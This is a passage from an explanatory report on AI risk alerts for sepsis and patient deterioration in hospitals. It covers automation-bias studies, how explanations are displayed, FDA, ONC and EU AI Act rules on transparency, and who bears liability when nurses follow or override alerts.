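If the system marked 44 of the 135 alerts as doubtful, and 40 of those were wrong, 40% of the unmarked alerts would be right (36 of 91), compared with 9% of the marked ones (four of 44). The marking would separate right alerts from wrong ones about as well as Choudhury's participants did by their own judgement, and a nurse could add her judgement to it. But staff might stop looking at marked alerts altogether and miss the four patients whose alerts were right.

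None of the experiments above tested such a warning, so the benefit is hypothetical. A general notice that the AI can make mistakes would help much less, because it would be the same for every alert. Teaching clinicians about AI is not an obvious substitute. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, greater knowledge of AI either made no difference to performance or was associated with worse performance.

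The wording of the alert may also matter. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people agreed more with AI that told them what to do than with AI that presented information neutrally. A nurse who reads "risk of deterioration has risen" may keep a more open mind than one who reads "start sepsis protocol". But the neutral version may only confuse a home-care worker who needs an instruction.

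### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues tested this in both their experiments. Half the participants made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The others saw the AI's answer at the start and later reconsidered with it hidden.

Final accuracy was the same whether the AI or the human went first. When the AI went first, more people were deferential, by about eight percentage points on average among the public and 19 points among physicians given written explanations. However, the difference among the public could be chance, and the measure for physicians has the problem described earlier. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for letting the human go first, which is stronger than their results justify. Jackson and colleagues found one study on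 the order of advice, in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

A nurse can't fully make up her mind before a risk alert, because the alert prompts her to think about the patient. A hospital could still send her to the bedside with a short message, ask her to record whether she is worried, and only then show the score and the reasons. If nurses already respond to alerts with a quick look at the patient, this would add only a few seconds. It would also give the physician both the nurse's judgment and the score, which would be at least partly independent. Delaying the reasons makes less sense when the list of factors would help her decide what to check. In the physiotherapy case, the nurse went straight to the heart rate because it was at the top of the list.

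### From photographs to live alerts

Most of this evidence comes from studies done in conditions very different from those on a ward. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 29 used images or video, 12 used written cases and four used heart tracings. Three included nurses, three were about triage or risk assessment, and only two took place in real clinical settings. In 12 studies, the researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a working AI.

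Some findings probably carry over to caregivers on a ward. People followed wrong advice more often than they should have in experiments on x-rays, skin conditions and sepsis, and working at night is unlikely to make them more careful. The finding that fluent text persuades people regardless of its accuracy comes from work on skin conditions, but it probably applies to other subjects too.

The size of the effects may differ between clinicians reading x-rays and nurses responding to alerts. A clinician who looks at an x-ray has nearly all the evidence in front of her, so a heatmap can only highlight something she can already see. A nurse with an alert can get new evidence by walking to the bed. An explanation of which measurement to repeat might help her much more than a heatmap helps a radiologist, but it might also help less, because she has other patients and, unlike a study participant,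 isn't paid specifically to read explanations.

A nurse's decision also differs from the one in these experiments, where participants had to commit to a diagnosis or accept a recommendation. She can look in on the patient, wait half an hour and look again, which gives her a chance to correct her mistakes about alerts, provided the patient isn't deteriorating too fast.

Xu's participants judged 12 photographs, and Fredriksdotter's clinicians saw one wrong prediction with each display, whereas a ward nurse may see hundreds of alerts in a year, most of them false. With repetition, she may learn which explanations tend to accompany false alerts, or she may stop reading the explanations by the second week. Only one study in Jackson and colleagues' review followed clinicians over time, and it lasted two weeks.

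An experiment on live alerts would answer much of this. A hospital could show explanations on some wards and not on others, with the same model and threshold, and record which alerts staff followed. If nurses follow 84% of right alerts without explanations, researchers would need roughly 730 right alerts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 89%. At 40 right alerts per 1,000 patients, each group would need about 18,000 patients, and somewhat more because patients on the same ward share nurses. A trial of this size is feasible, since the trial of CONCERN covered more than 60,000 hospital stays.

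## What regulators require to be explained

Regulators have written their rules without the results of such a trial. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which alert software counts as a medical device, and another part of the health department sets standards for the electronic record systems that run many alerts. The European Union treats most of these alerts as medical devices and will soon treat them as high-risk AI too. Most of the rules concern information about the model. Few require an explanation of an individual score, and almost none give the nurse a right to see one.

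### Four conditions for escaping device regulation

American law normally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, so the FDA can ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which covers only software that meets all four of these conditions:

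1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

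Under the fourth condition, developers can choose to let a professional see what a recommendation is based on and judge it herself. If they do, and they meet the other conditions, they don't need the FDA's permission. Otherwise, they can still offer the software, but they generally have to satisfy the FDA that it works.

The FDA has revised its guidance on the exemption several times. FDA slides list drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final version in September 2022 and a new one on January 6, 2026, which the agency reissued on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer can take another approach that satisfies the law. The law firm Cooley calls the 2026 updates incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

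### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The 2026 guidance relaxes the FDA's policy on software that gives only one answer. The FDA considers that a program that issues a specific diagnosis or instruction directs the professional's judgement instead of supporting it, and so fails the third condition. But the agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets all the other requirements.

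One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA's concession would cover that program, but not a version that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. For lung transplants, the concession can cover software that estimates the risk of death within 90 days or a year to help with planning before the operation, but not software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can escalate care immediately. Most risk alerts predict events hours ahead, so the concession helps few of them.

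Urgency matters because of the fourth condition. The FDA thinks a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions can't meet it. (The January 29 reissue only tidied this up, by deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition.)

The agency connects this to automation bias. A professional may follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no alert prompted her, and the FDA expects both errors to become more common when she has no time to consider other information. It cites only one 2004 conference paper for this, but the one later experiment on time limits in Jackson and colleagues' review also found that hurried clinicians relied on the AI.

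### A sepsis alert against the four conditions

Suppose a hospital's software combines laboratory results with the vital signs nurses record every four hours and sends the message "High risk of sepsis. Score 71."

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Probably passes | Separate routine measurements generally aren't a pattern, but continuous or frequently repeated ones can be. |
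| 2. Medical information | Probably passes | Test results and vital signs in the record normally qualify. |
| 3. Supports a professional | Fails | The message is a specific diagnostic output. |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Fails | The decision is urgent. |

The FDA reaches the same answer in its own examples. It classifies software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, and alerts a professional, as a device. It also classifies software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration as a device. The software in the second example fails the first two conditions as well, because the agency counts hourly readings as a pattern.

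A better explanation wouldn't stop the alert from counting as a device, because the alert would still be urgent. This holds whether the hospital adds a SHAP list, publishes every weight or replaces the model with a score that nurses can add up by hand. Even a computerised NEWS alarm would presumably be a device on this reasoning. Rudin's readable models therefore get no regulatory advantage in the situation where she thinks they matter most.

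The FDA's assumption about time is debatable, because an urgent decision often leaves time to read a short explanation, though perhaps not to check how the model was built. Epic's newer sepsis model typically warned staff more than an hour before they acted, and a nurse can read three contributing factors in well under a minute.

But the strict American rule for urgent alerts, which favors proof that a model works over an explanation of its output, has a practical advantage. Without it, a vendor could add a list of factors to an untested sepsis model and claim that nurses could review its basis. The experiments give little reason to think such a list would protect patients from a bad model.

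Not every risk alert is urgent. The FDA gives no example of a fall-risk score, but one that a hospital calculates at admission and presents with a few precautions for the nurse to consider might meet all four conditions. A bed-sensor alarm that analyses continuous readings and warns that the patient is getting up almost certainly wouldn't.

### What the FDA counts as a reviewable basis

For software that can qualify, the FDA recommends disclosing four things in the software or its labelling:

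- its purpose, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers
- the inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them and what quality they must have
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the data and the results
- relevant facts about this patient, with a warning about missing, corrupted or unexpected values

Most of this is model documentation, but the last item differs from patient to patient. The FDA also says it is helpful for professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient to the criteria in a guideline. It expects developers to provide adequate background information however complex or secret the software is, and to put the most useful details first so that readers aren't overwhelmed. Some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information.

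One of the agency's examples shows how much explanation it expects. A program reads a patient's records after her annual mammogram and suggests follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and discloses its purpose, intended patients and overall performance. Although the decision isn't urgent, the program still fails the fourth condition because the professional can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the developer kept the training and test data separate, what mix of patients those data included, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

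That last reason is the closest the FDA comes to asking for a case-level explanation. A SHAP list might satisfy it, though the agency doesn't name any method or say how accurate the explanation has to be. The only consequence of leaving it out is that the software counts as a device. The most detailed American description of a good explanation applies to software for unhurried decisions, and the developer of a sepsis alert can't qualify for the exemption by following it.

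### Patients, relatives and home-care workers

Software that gives recommendations to patients or lay caregivers can't qualify for the exemption, because the third condition requires the recommendations to go to a health care professional. The FDA defines a professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide health care. Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses count, and a nursing assistant with a state certificate may count. Uncertified home-care workers and family caregivers don't.

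If a company's software sent the same non-urgent advice to a visiting nurse and a home-care worker, it might be exempt from regulation when advising the nurse but would be regulated as a medical device when advising the worker. This is sensible because the exemption depends on a reader who can judge the basis of the advice, and the worker may not be trained to do so.

But a home-care worker still isn't guaranteed an explanation she can use. The FDA's landing page for the guidance confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. Under some of those policies, the agency chooses not to enforce device requirements for lower-risk products. An alert that told a home-care worker to call an ambulance would be hard to describe as low-risk. If the FDA did review it, the developer would have to show that she could use it safely, which would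 probably help her more than a list of inputs.

### What two authorised sepsis tools had to disclose

In April 2024 FDA (2024) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by a company called Prenosis. It was a new type of device, so the agency also set the conditions, known as special controls, for every later product of the same type:

| Stage | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Before sale | Tests on representative patients who weren't in the training data, with results by site and demographic group. Tests of what happens when inputs are missing. Evidence that users can interpret the output correctly. |
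| On the label | The development and test data, the results, and any groups for whom the tool may do worse. Its inputs and outputs, how to interpret them, and when performance may fall short. A warning not to use it as the sole basis for judging sepsis. |
| After sale | A plan to monitor performance, find the causes of any change and tell users how well the tool currently works. |

The software must also present its output with the information needed to interpret it. The FDA names overreliance as one of the risks, but addresses it through user testing, labelling and this information. None of the special controls requires the software to give a reason for an individual patient's score.

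Prenosis supplies reasons for its score anyway. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces, includes a sample screen for a 56-year-old patient with a score of 92 out of 100. Separate lists show what raised his risk, including 63 breaths a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and what lowered it, including his platelet count and age. A third list shows that his albumin result was unavailable. A link labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?" leads to the model documentation.

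The model is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the lists come from SHAP values that the software estimates by simulation. The patient in the sample has a white cell count of 11.5, which is slightly above the usual normal range but is listed among the factors *lowering* his risk. The summary warns that the relationship between inputs and estimates can be complex, but a nurse could reasonably wonder how to act on that entry. The sample is also an easy case, because a nurse can see without a list of factors that a patient breathing 63 times a minute is in trouble.

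The label has to make clear that a score of 20 doesn't mean a 20% chance of sepsis. In the Innolitics copy, scores from 30.6 to 87.2 all fall into the "high" category, so two patients in that category may have very different scores.

A clinician orders the ImmunoScore once, like a blood test, for a patient whom staff already suspect of having sepsis, so it isn't a risk alert in the usual sense. On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared a tool that monitors patients continuously and raises a flag automatically. It comes from Bayesian Health, which managed the TREWS deployments. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reproduces the FDA's letter and the company's summary.

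The tool uses 115 pieces of information and displays "Sepsis Risk High" with a summary of clinical factors that may have contributed. The company tested it on 7,732 hospital visits and stays, 233 of which involved sepsis. It correctly flagged 185 of these (79.4%) within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, and falsely flagged 784 of the others, so about one in five flagged visits or stays was flagged correctly. But a patient can be flagged several times, and only 221 of the 1,895 individual flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 11.7%.

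The tool also missed the company's preset target for sensitivity, which was that the lower end of the confidence interval would exceed 80%. It was 74.2%. The FDA cleared the tool based on its overall performance, taking into account that it screens everyone who comes to the emergency department, where only about 3% had sepsis. That may have been reasonable, since few sepsis alerts do much better. Still, a hospital shouldn't take clearance to mean that most of a tool's alerts are right or that it met every target.

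CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the company calls this the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it. If so, Epic's sepsis models, which hundreds of hospitals were already using for that purpose, had no such clearance. The FDA's guidance describes which software the agency intends to regulate, but evidently many hospitals can adopt a model before the agency does so.

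### The rise and repeal of the federal model card

Hospitals had a second source of information about models supplied with the record system. ONC, the federal office that certifies electronic health record software, published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). The rule required developers of certified software to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools, which in practice meant a model card.

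The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, summarises what developers had to disclose about a tool, including its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of its training and test data, who developed and funded it, and whether it used demographic or social information about patients. Developers had until December 31, 2024, to make this available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link. They also had to assess and manage risks, including the risk that people would not understand the tool.

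The rule addressed the gaps that Lu and colleagues had found in Epic's briefs. A hospital could look up what a fall-risk model was for without negotiating with the vendor, but it would still not learn why the model had flagged a particular patient. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the requirement applied to tools supplied as part of certified software, so a separate company selling its own sepsis app could fall outside it.

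Less than a year after the deadline, the office, by then renamed ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop the requirement. Its HTI-5 proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025) on December 29, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, including the one for decision support.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the agency justified removing the model card by saying that nobody had demonstrated its clinical utility and that repeal matched the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The health department, HHS, likewise presented the whole proposal as serving the president's deregulatory orders.

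Hospitals objected, but the final HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes the source-attribute and risk-management requirements. The removal takes effect on December 28, 2026, almost exactly two years after the requirements began.

The agency had reason to question the model card's utility, since even Duke's team said its label still needed rigorous testing. But the card matters more to purchasing committees and analysts than to nurses. A committee can use it to reject a model built on patients unlike the hospital's own, and an analyst can use it to decide what to test. Any benefit would show up in the models that hospitals declined to buy or switched off, and researchers had only two years to look for it.

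The repeal matters most for models without FDA clearance, because they have no FDA-required label either. Vendors can keep publishing model cards, but only hospitals with bargaining power can insist on them.

### A duty to look for discrimination

Hospitals still have a duty that is harder to meet without that information. Under 45 CFR 92.210, a 2024 health department rule, organisations that receive federal health funding must not discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The definition covers both complex algorithms and paper flowcharts.

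They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This covers many risk alerts because they use age, including the ImmunoScore and the invented model that gave a 78-year-old woman six points for hers. A model may use age, and there are good medical reasons for it, but the hospital has to know that it does and consider whether the result is unfair.

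This rule puts pressure on hospitals to ask vendors what goes into their models, but it doesn't require anyone to explain anything to the nurse or the patient. HTI-1 had required some vendors to publish this information in advance. From the end of December 2026, those vendors no longer have to publish it, but hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to find out.

A model can perform worse for Black patients without using race as an input. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, but carrying out the specific duty to look for suspect inputs wouldn't identify it.

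### What the EU's AI Act asks of vendors and hospitals

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if European device law requires an independent body to assess the device, as it generally does for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Most model-based sepsis and deterioration alerts are therefore high-risk. A computerised NEWS chart can also be a medical device, but it probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and people wrote all of the chart's rules.

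Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions, much like an American device label, must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight, along with its performance for particular groups where appropriate.

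The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. If a sepsis model has a SHAP display, the vendor has to document it. The words "where applicable" suggest that a system without one can still comply. Article 13 doesn't clearly require reasons for an output, though someone could argue that it does because nobody can properly interpret a bare score. A vendor that reported its error rate honestly and gave clear instructions would have a good reply to that argument.

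Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, disregard or override its output. A nurse who must escalate every score above 65 can hardly exercise this kind of oversight, even if she understands the score well.

Under Article 26, the hospital or care home must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement may be the most useful one for nurses, because they can use it to argue against a protocol that makes a nurse responsible for an alert but forbids her to reject it. The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, though the logs may record scores without the reasons for them.

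### When a patient can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to an explanation, but it doesn't cover most risk alerts. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

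The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are classed as high-risk through Annex I instead. A patient who wants to know why a sepsis alert did or didn't flag him therefore can't rely on Article 86 just because the software is a high-risk medical device. Article 26's duty to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them is also limited to Annex III systems.

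Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients and prioritise ambulances. Suppose an emergency department uses a model to rank arrivals, and a man with chest pain waits four hours because the model rated him low priority. He could ask the hospital what part the model played and what the decision was based on. The hospital might answer that the model ranked him low mainly because his pulse and blood pressure were normal, and that the triage nurse agreed with the ranking. It wouldn't necessarily have to give him SHAP values.

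Some systems will be hard to classify. An emergency department might buy a sepsis alert to prompt blood tests and then start using it to decide who sees a doctor first. The second use looks like triage, even if the vendor never intended it. Since the Act classifies systems largely by intended purpose, the patient's right could depend on how the vendor describes the system's purpose as well as on what happened to the patient.

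These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The earlier date can therefore apply to an emergency triage system, while the later date applies to an ordinary ward alert.

The rules for medical devices may change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to a different part of Annex I. If lawmakers adopted that change, Articles 13, 14 and 26 would no longer apply directly to systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. The Commission could write similar requirements into device law, but until it did, hospitals would not know how much transparency the law would still require.

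### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Patients can generally ask for the data a hospital holds about them, which should include any stored risk score. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, broadly those a system makes alone and that significantly affect a person.

Most alerts fall outside the EU's rules on automated decisions because a nurse or physician decides what to do. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a hospital that used a score to determine who got the last intensive care bed might owe the patient an explanation, even if a physician signed the form. An alert that only prompts a nurse to check on a patient is unlikely to affect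 the patient significantly enough for the rules to apply.

The court added in 2025 that a complicated formula isn't a sufficient explanation. People should learn how the system used their data, and it might be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result. Some German cardiologists feared that this type of explanation, called a counterfactual, could prompt the wrong treatment. It suits a patient challenging a past decision better than a clinician choosing the next step.

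### Who is owed an explanation, and of what

These rules often use similar words, such as "transparent" and "interpret", for different recipients and different kinds of information.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What it covers | Does it apply to an ordinary sepsis alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption, fourth condition | The professional | The model and relevant facts about the patient | No, because the alert is urgent |
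| FDA special controls for sepsis software | The FDA, then users | The model | Yes, if the FDA reviews it |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Users of certified record software | The model | Only if supplied with that software, and only until December 28, 2026 |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | No one directly; the hospital has to investigate | Inputs such as race and age | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital or other deployer | The model, and any explanation features | From August 2, 2028, unless the law changes |
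| AI Act, Article 86 | The patient | The decision in his case | No, unless the system falls under Annex III, as triage does |
| GDPR, automated decisions | The patient | How the system used his data | Rarely, because a person normally decides |

In Europe, the rights to an explanation of an individual case belong to patients, and they are strongest where the score determines what happens or who is treated first. This is close to Blackman and Veerapen's position that an opaque system may advise a clinician but shouldn't decide alone. However, a patient's right depends on what the hospital can find out. If the triage nurse saw only "low priority" and the vendor kept no record of the reasons, the hospital can describe the nurse's decision but little of the model's part in it.

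None of these rules gives the nurse an equivalent right. She may benefit from the label, the training and the authority to override, but the vendor and the hospital that chose the product largely decide whether she sees a reason for the score. Both authorised sepsis tools show contributing factors, although the FDA's special controls don't require it.

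## Who is answerable when an alert is followed or ignored

The vendor and the hospital decide what the nurse sees, but if the patient comes to harm, she is often the first person who has to explain. Her manager, the patient's family, a lawyer or the state board that licenses her may ask what she did about the alert. Whether she, her employer or the vendor has to pay damages depends mainly on negligence law.

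### The standard of care

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States generally has to show that a caregiver owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured them as a result. The standard is what a reasonably competent nurse or physician would have done in the same circumstances, and expert witnesses usually describe it to the court. Employers normally pay for their employees' negligence at work, so a patient who sues a nurse will usually sue the hospital too.

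*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines whether physicians are liable for following or rejecting AI advice, depending on whether the advice is correct and whether it matches standard care. It concludes that under current law, physicians risk liability only if they depart from the standard of care and the patient is injured. A physician who rejects unusual advice and gives the standard treatment is probably safe from liability, even if the advice would have saved the patient. The legally safest way to use AI is therefore to confirm what the physician would have done anyway. Using a sepsis alert this way would defeat its purpose, which is to find patients whom staff haven't noticed.

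Price, Gerke and Cohen expected the standard of care to change as AI became more common. A hospital can speed this up by writing the alert into a protocol. If the protocol says to call a physician at a score of 65, a nurse who doesn't call has departed from what her hospital treats as proper care.

A protocol alone doesn't determine who is answerable. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old lost part of his leg after a tight cast cut off his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury treat the hospital's bylaws and accreditation standards as evidence of proper care, but not as conclusive proof. It also said that nurses who saw the danger had to tell the physician, and to notify hospital authorities if he did nothing. Those nurses had no risk score to alert them, and a nurse today can likewise be negligent for failing to notice that a patient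 is in danger when no alert has flagged it.

### One alert, four outcomes

Suppose a 70-year-old man with asthma is recovering from bowel surgery. At 2 a.m. his nurse receives the message "High risk of sepsis. Score 71." Under the protocol, she should call the physician. The patient is awake, says he feels fine and has a normal temperature. His pulse is 112, but she gave him a nebuliser for his asthma half an hour ago, and the drug in it speeds up the heart. The score rose mainly because of his pulse and a raised lactate level in a recent blood test, but the message doesn't include either. Either sepsis or the nebuliser could explain both.

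| What happens | Nurse has to justify | Physician has to justify | Hospital has to justify | Developer has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She calls, and he has sepsis | Any delay in calling | Any delay in treating him | Whether enough staff were on duty | Little |
| She calls, and he doesn't | What she told the physician | Treating him on that evidence | Its threshold and protocol | An error rate worse than it claimed |
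| She overrides, and he has sepsis | Departing from the protocol | Missing the lactate result, if he saw it | Her training and the number of false alerts she gets | Giving no reason for the score |
| She overrides, and he doesn't | Departing from the protocol | Nothing | Whether it learns from the override | An error rate worse than it claimed |

If the caregiver calls about a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, nobody has an injury to sue over. If the patient dies despite the call, the time of the alert becomes important, because the family may ask why the record shows an alert at 2:00 but no antibiotics until 5:10. A stored explanation that listed the patient's lactate would make the delay look worse.

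Suppose the nurse calls the physician, he orders antibiotics, and the patient, who doesn't have sepsis, has a severe allergic reaction. The nurse's call is easy to defend because it was quick and the protocol required it. The physician has more to answer for, since a score of 71 isn't a diagnosis. A list of the factors behind the score might have prompted him to ask about the nebuliser. If he had the list and didn't ask, the patient's lawyer could hold that against him. Without a list, he could say that nobody told him why the score was high, but he could have looked up both values in the record.

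The nurse faces the greatest legal risk when she overrides an alert and the patient turns out to have sepsis. A lawyer can say that the hospital's own system warned her and she ignored it. Her best protection is a note written at the time, such as "Pulse 112 after nebuliser, temperature normal, alert and comfortable. Recheck at 2:30", provided she did the recheck. If the alert had listed the lactate, she could have addressed it in the note or asked the physician about it. But it would also have been much harder for her to say she didn't know about it.

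A missing explanation doesn't fully protect a nurse from blame, because she was supposed to assess the patient anyway. The hospital's software may also calculate an explanation that she never sees. If a review panel finds "lactate +12" in the log two years later, it may wrongly assume that she read it. Hospitals should therefore store what appeared on the screen as well as what the software calculated.

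The family would still have to prove that the delay killed him. Even if slow responses caused the whole difference in deaths in the Johns Hopkins study, they would account for fewer than one in five deaths among patients whose clinicians responded slowly. Families normally have to show that negligence more likely than not caused the death, so the average figure wouldn't be enough. An expert could argue that this patient had a better chance than most, and some states allow claims for a lost chance of survival.

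If a caregiver overrides an alert and the person in her care sleeps until morning, she has made the right decision but still broken the protocol. Scientific American describes a similar case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, an experienced nurse, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with the extra fluid, and refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

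The woman may well have had sepsis, since Hart objected to the treatment, not the diagnosis. A list of the factors behind the score might not have helped him. He was lucky that a physician was standing nearby, but he needed a protocol that allowed for kidney failure or a clear right to refuse, and the hospital was responsible for both.

### What mock jurors make of a rejected warning

American courts have said little about modern risk alerts. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha found 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to software, most of it simpler than today's models. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to imagine being jurors.

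In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician more favourably if he gave standard care, and also if he followed the AI. Accepting advice to give standard care therefore protected him, while rejecting it counted against him. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave him no extra protection.

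This differs slightly from what Price, Gerke and Cohen expected, because these participants gave weight to the AI's advice as well as the standard of care. When a nurse's protocol requires her to act on the alert, the advice and the standard of care both favour calling the physician.

A later experiment is closer to her situation. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to 1,334 participants a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it.

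Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. This matters for the nurse, because a jury told only that the computer warned her would probably blame her more than one that also knew seven in ten of its warnings are false. An honestly reported error rate in the model documentation may therefore protect her better than a list of factors would. She would not have that defence if the hospital never tested its model.

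These participants read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Participants may also have felt that the radiologists had no excuse, because they had the image in front of them. A nurse caring for 20 patients might get more sympathy.

### When a physician's review protects the hospital

In the first experiment in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 299 people, nearly all from the UK, read about a patient who was harmed after care from a physician, an AI, or both together. They rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. The hospital's average responsibility rating was 5.80 for the AI alone, 5.10 for the physician with AI, and 4.67 for the physician alone.

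The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together, which Choi and colleagues call autonomous, sequential and interactive. The physician was most involved in the interactive version.

| Who provided the care | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
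| Sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Minimal involvement by a physician did not improve the hospital's reputation. Only interactive review clearly reduced blame and complaints compared with AI alone. It brought the hospital's share of responsibility almost down to the level for a physician alone. Legal action followed the same pattern, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

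The researchers' department, the Institute of Metabolic Science (2026), says the results show the importance of visible and meaningful physician oversight. That may be good advice, but participants rated only the hospital. If they blamed the hospital less when a physician had reviewed the AI's output closely, they may have blamed the physician more. A hospital could then protect itself by making a caregiver's review look thorough, whether or not the review catches any mistakes. The experiments also described physicians, so they don't show what people would think of a nurse who checked an alert before calling anyone.

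Clinicians seem to expect blame for adverse events involving AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible for such an event, and another 48% thought the clinician would share responsibility with someone else. None held the developer solely responsible. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 29 doctors. Patients surveyed for *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis* spread the blame for a misdiagnosis more widely, with 76% holding the hospital accountable, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer.

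### The nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied Sepsis Watch with Watkins, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human closest to an automated system can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the people who built it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

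One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open. Many people blamed the operators, who had relied on the panel.

In *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues argue that the usual arrangement, in which software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or rejects it, reduces the clinician to a "sense check". She remains legally responsible for the decision, although she can't see or control how the software reached its recommendation. They also worry about the distress clinicians suffer after harming a patient, which may be worse if the clinicians never understood the system.

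Lawton and colleagues focus mainly on England, where the National Health Service normally pays compensation for its employees' negligence. A nurse there is unlikely to have to pay damages herself, but she could still lose her job or her registration, or spend two years waiting for an inquiry to finish.

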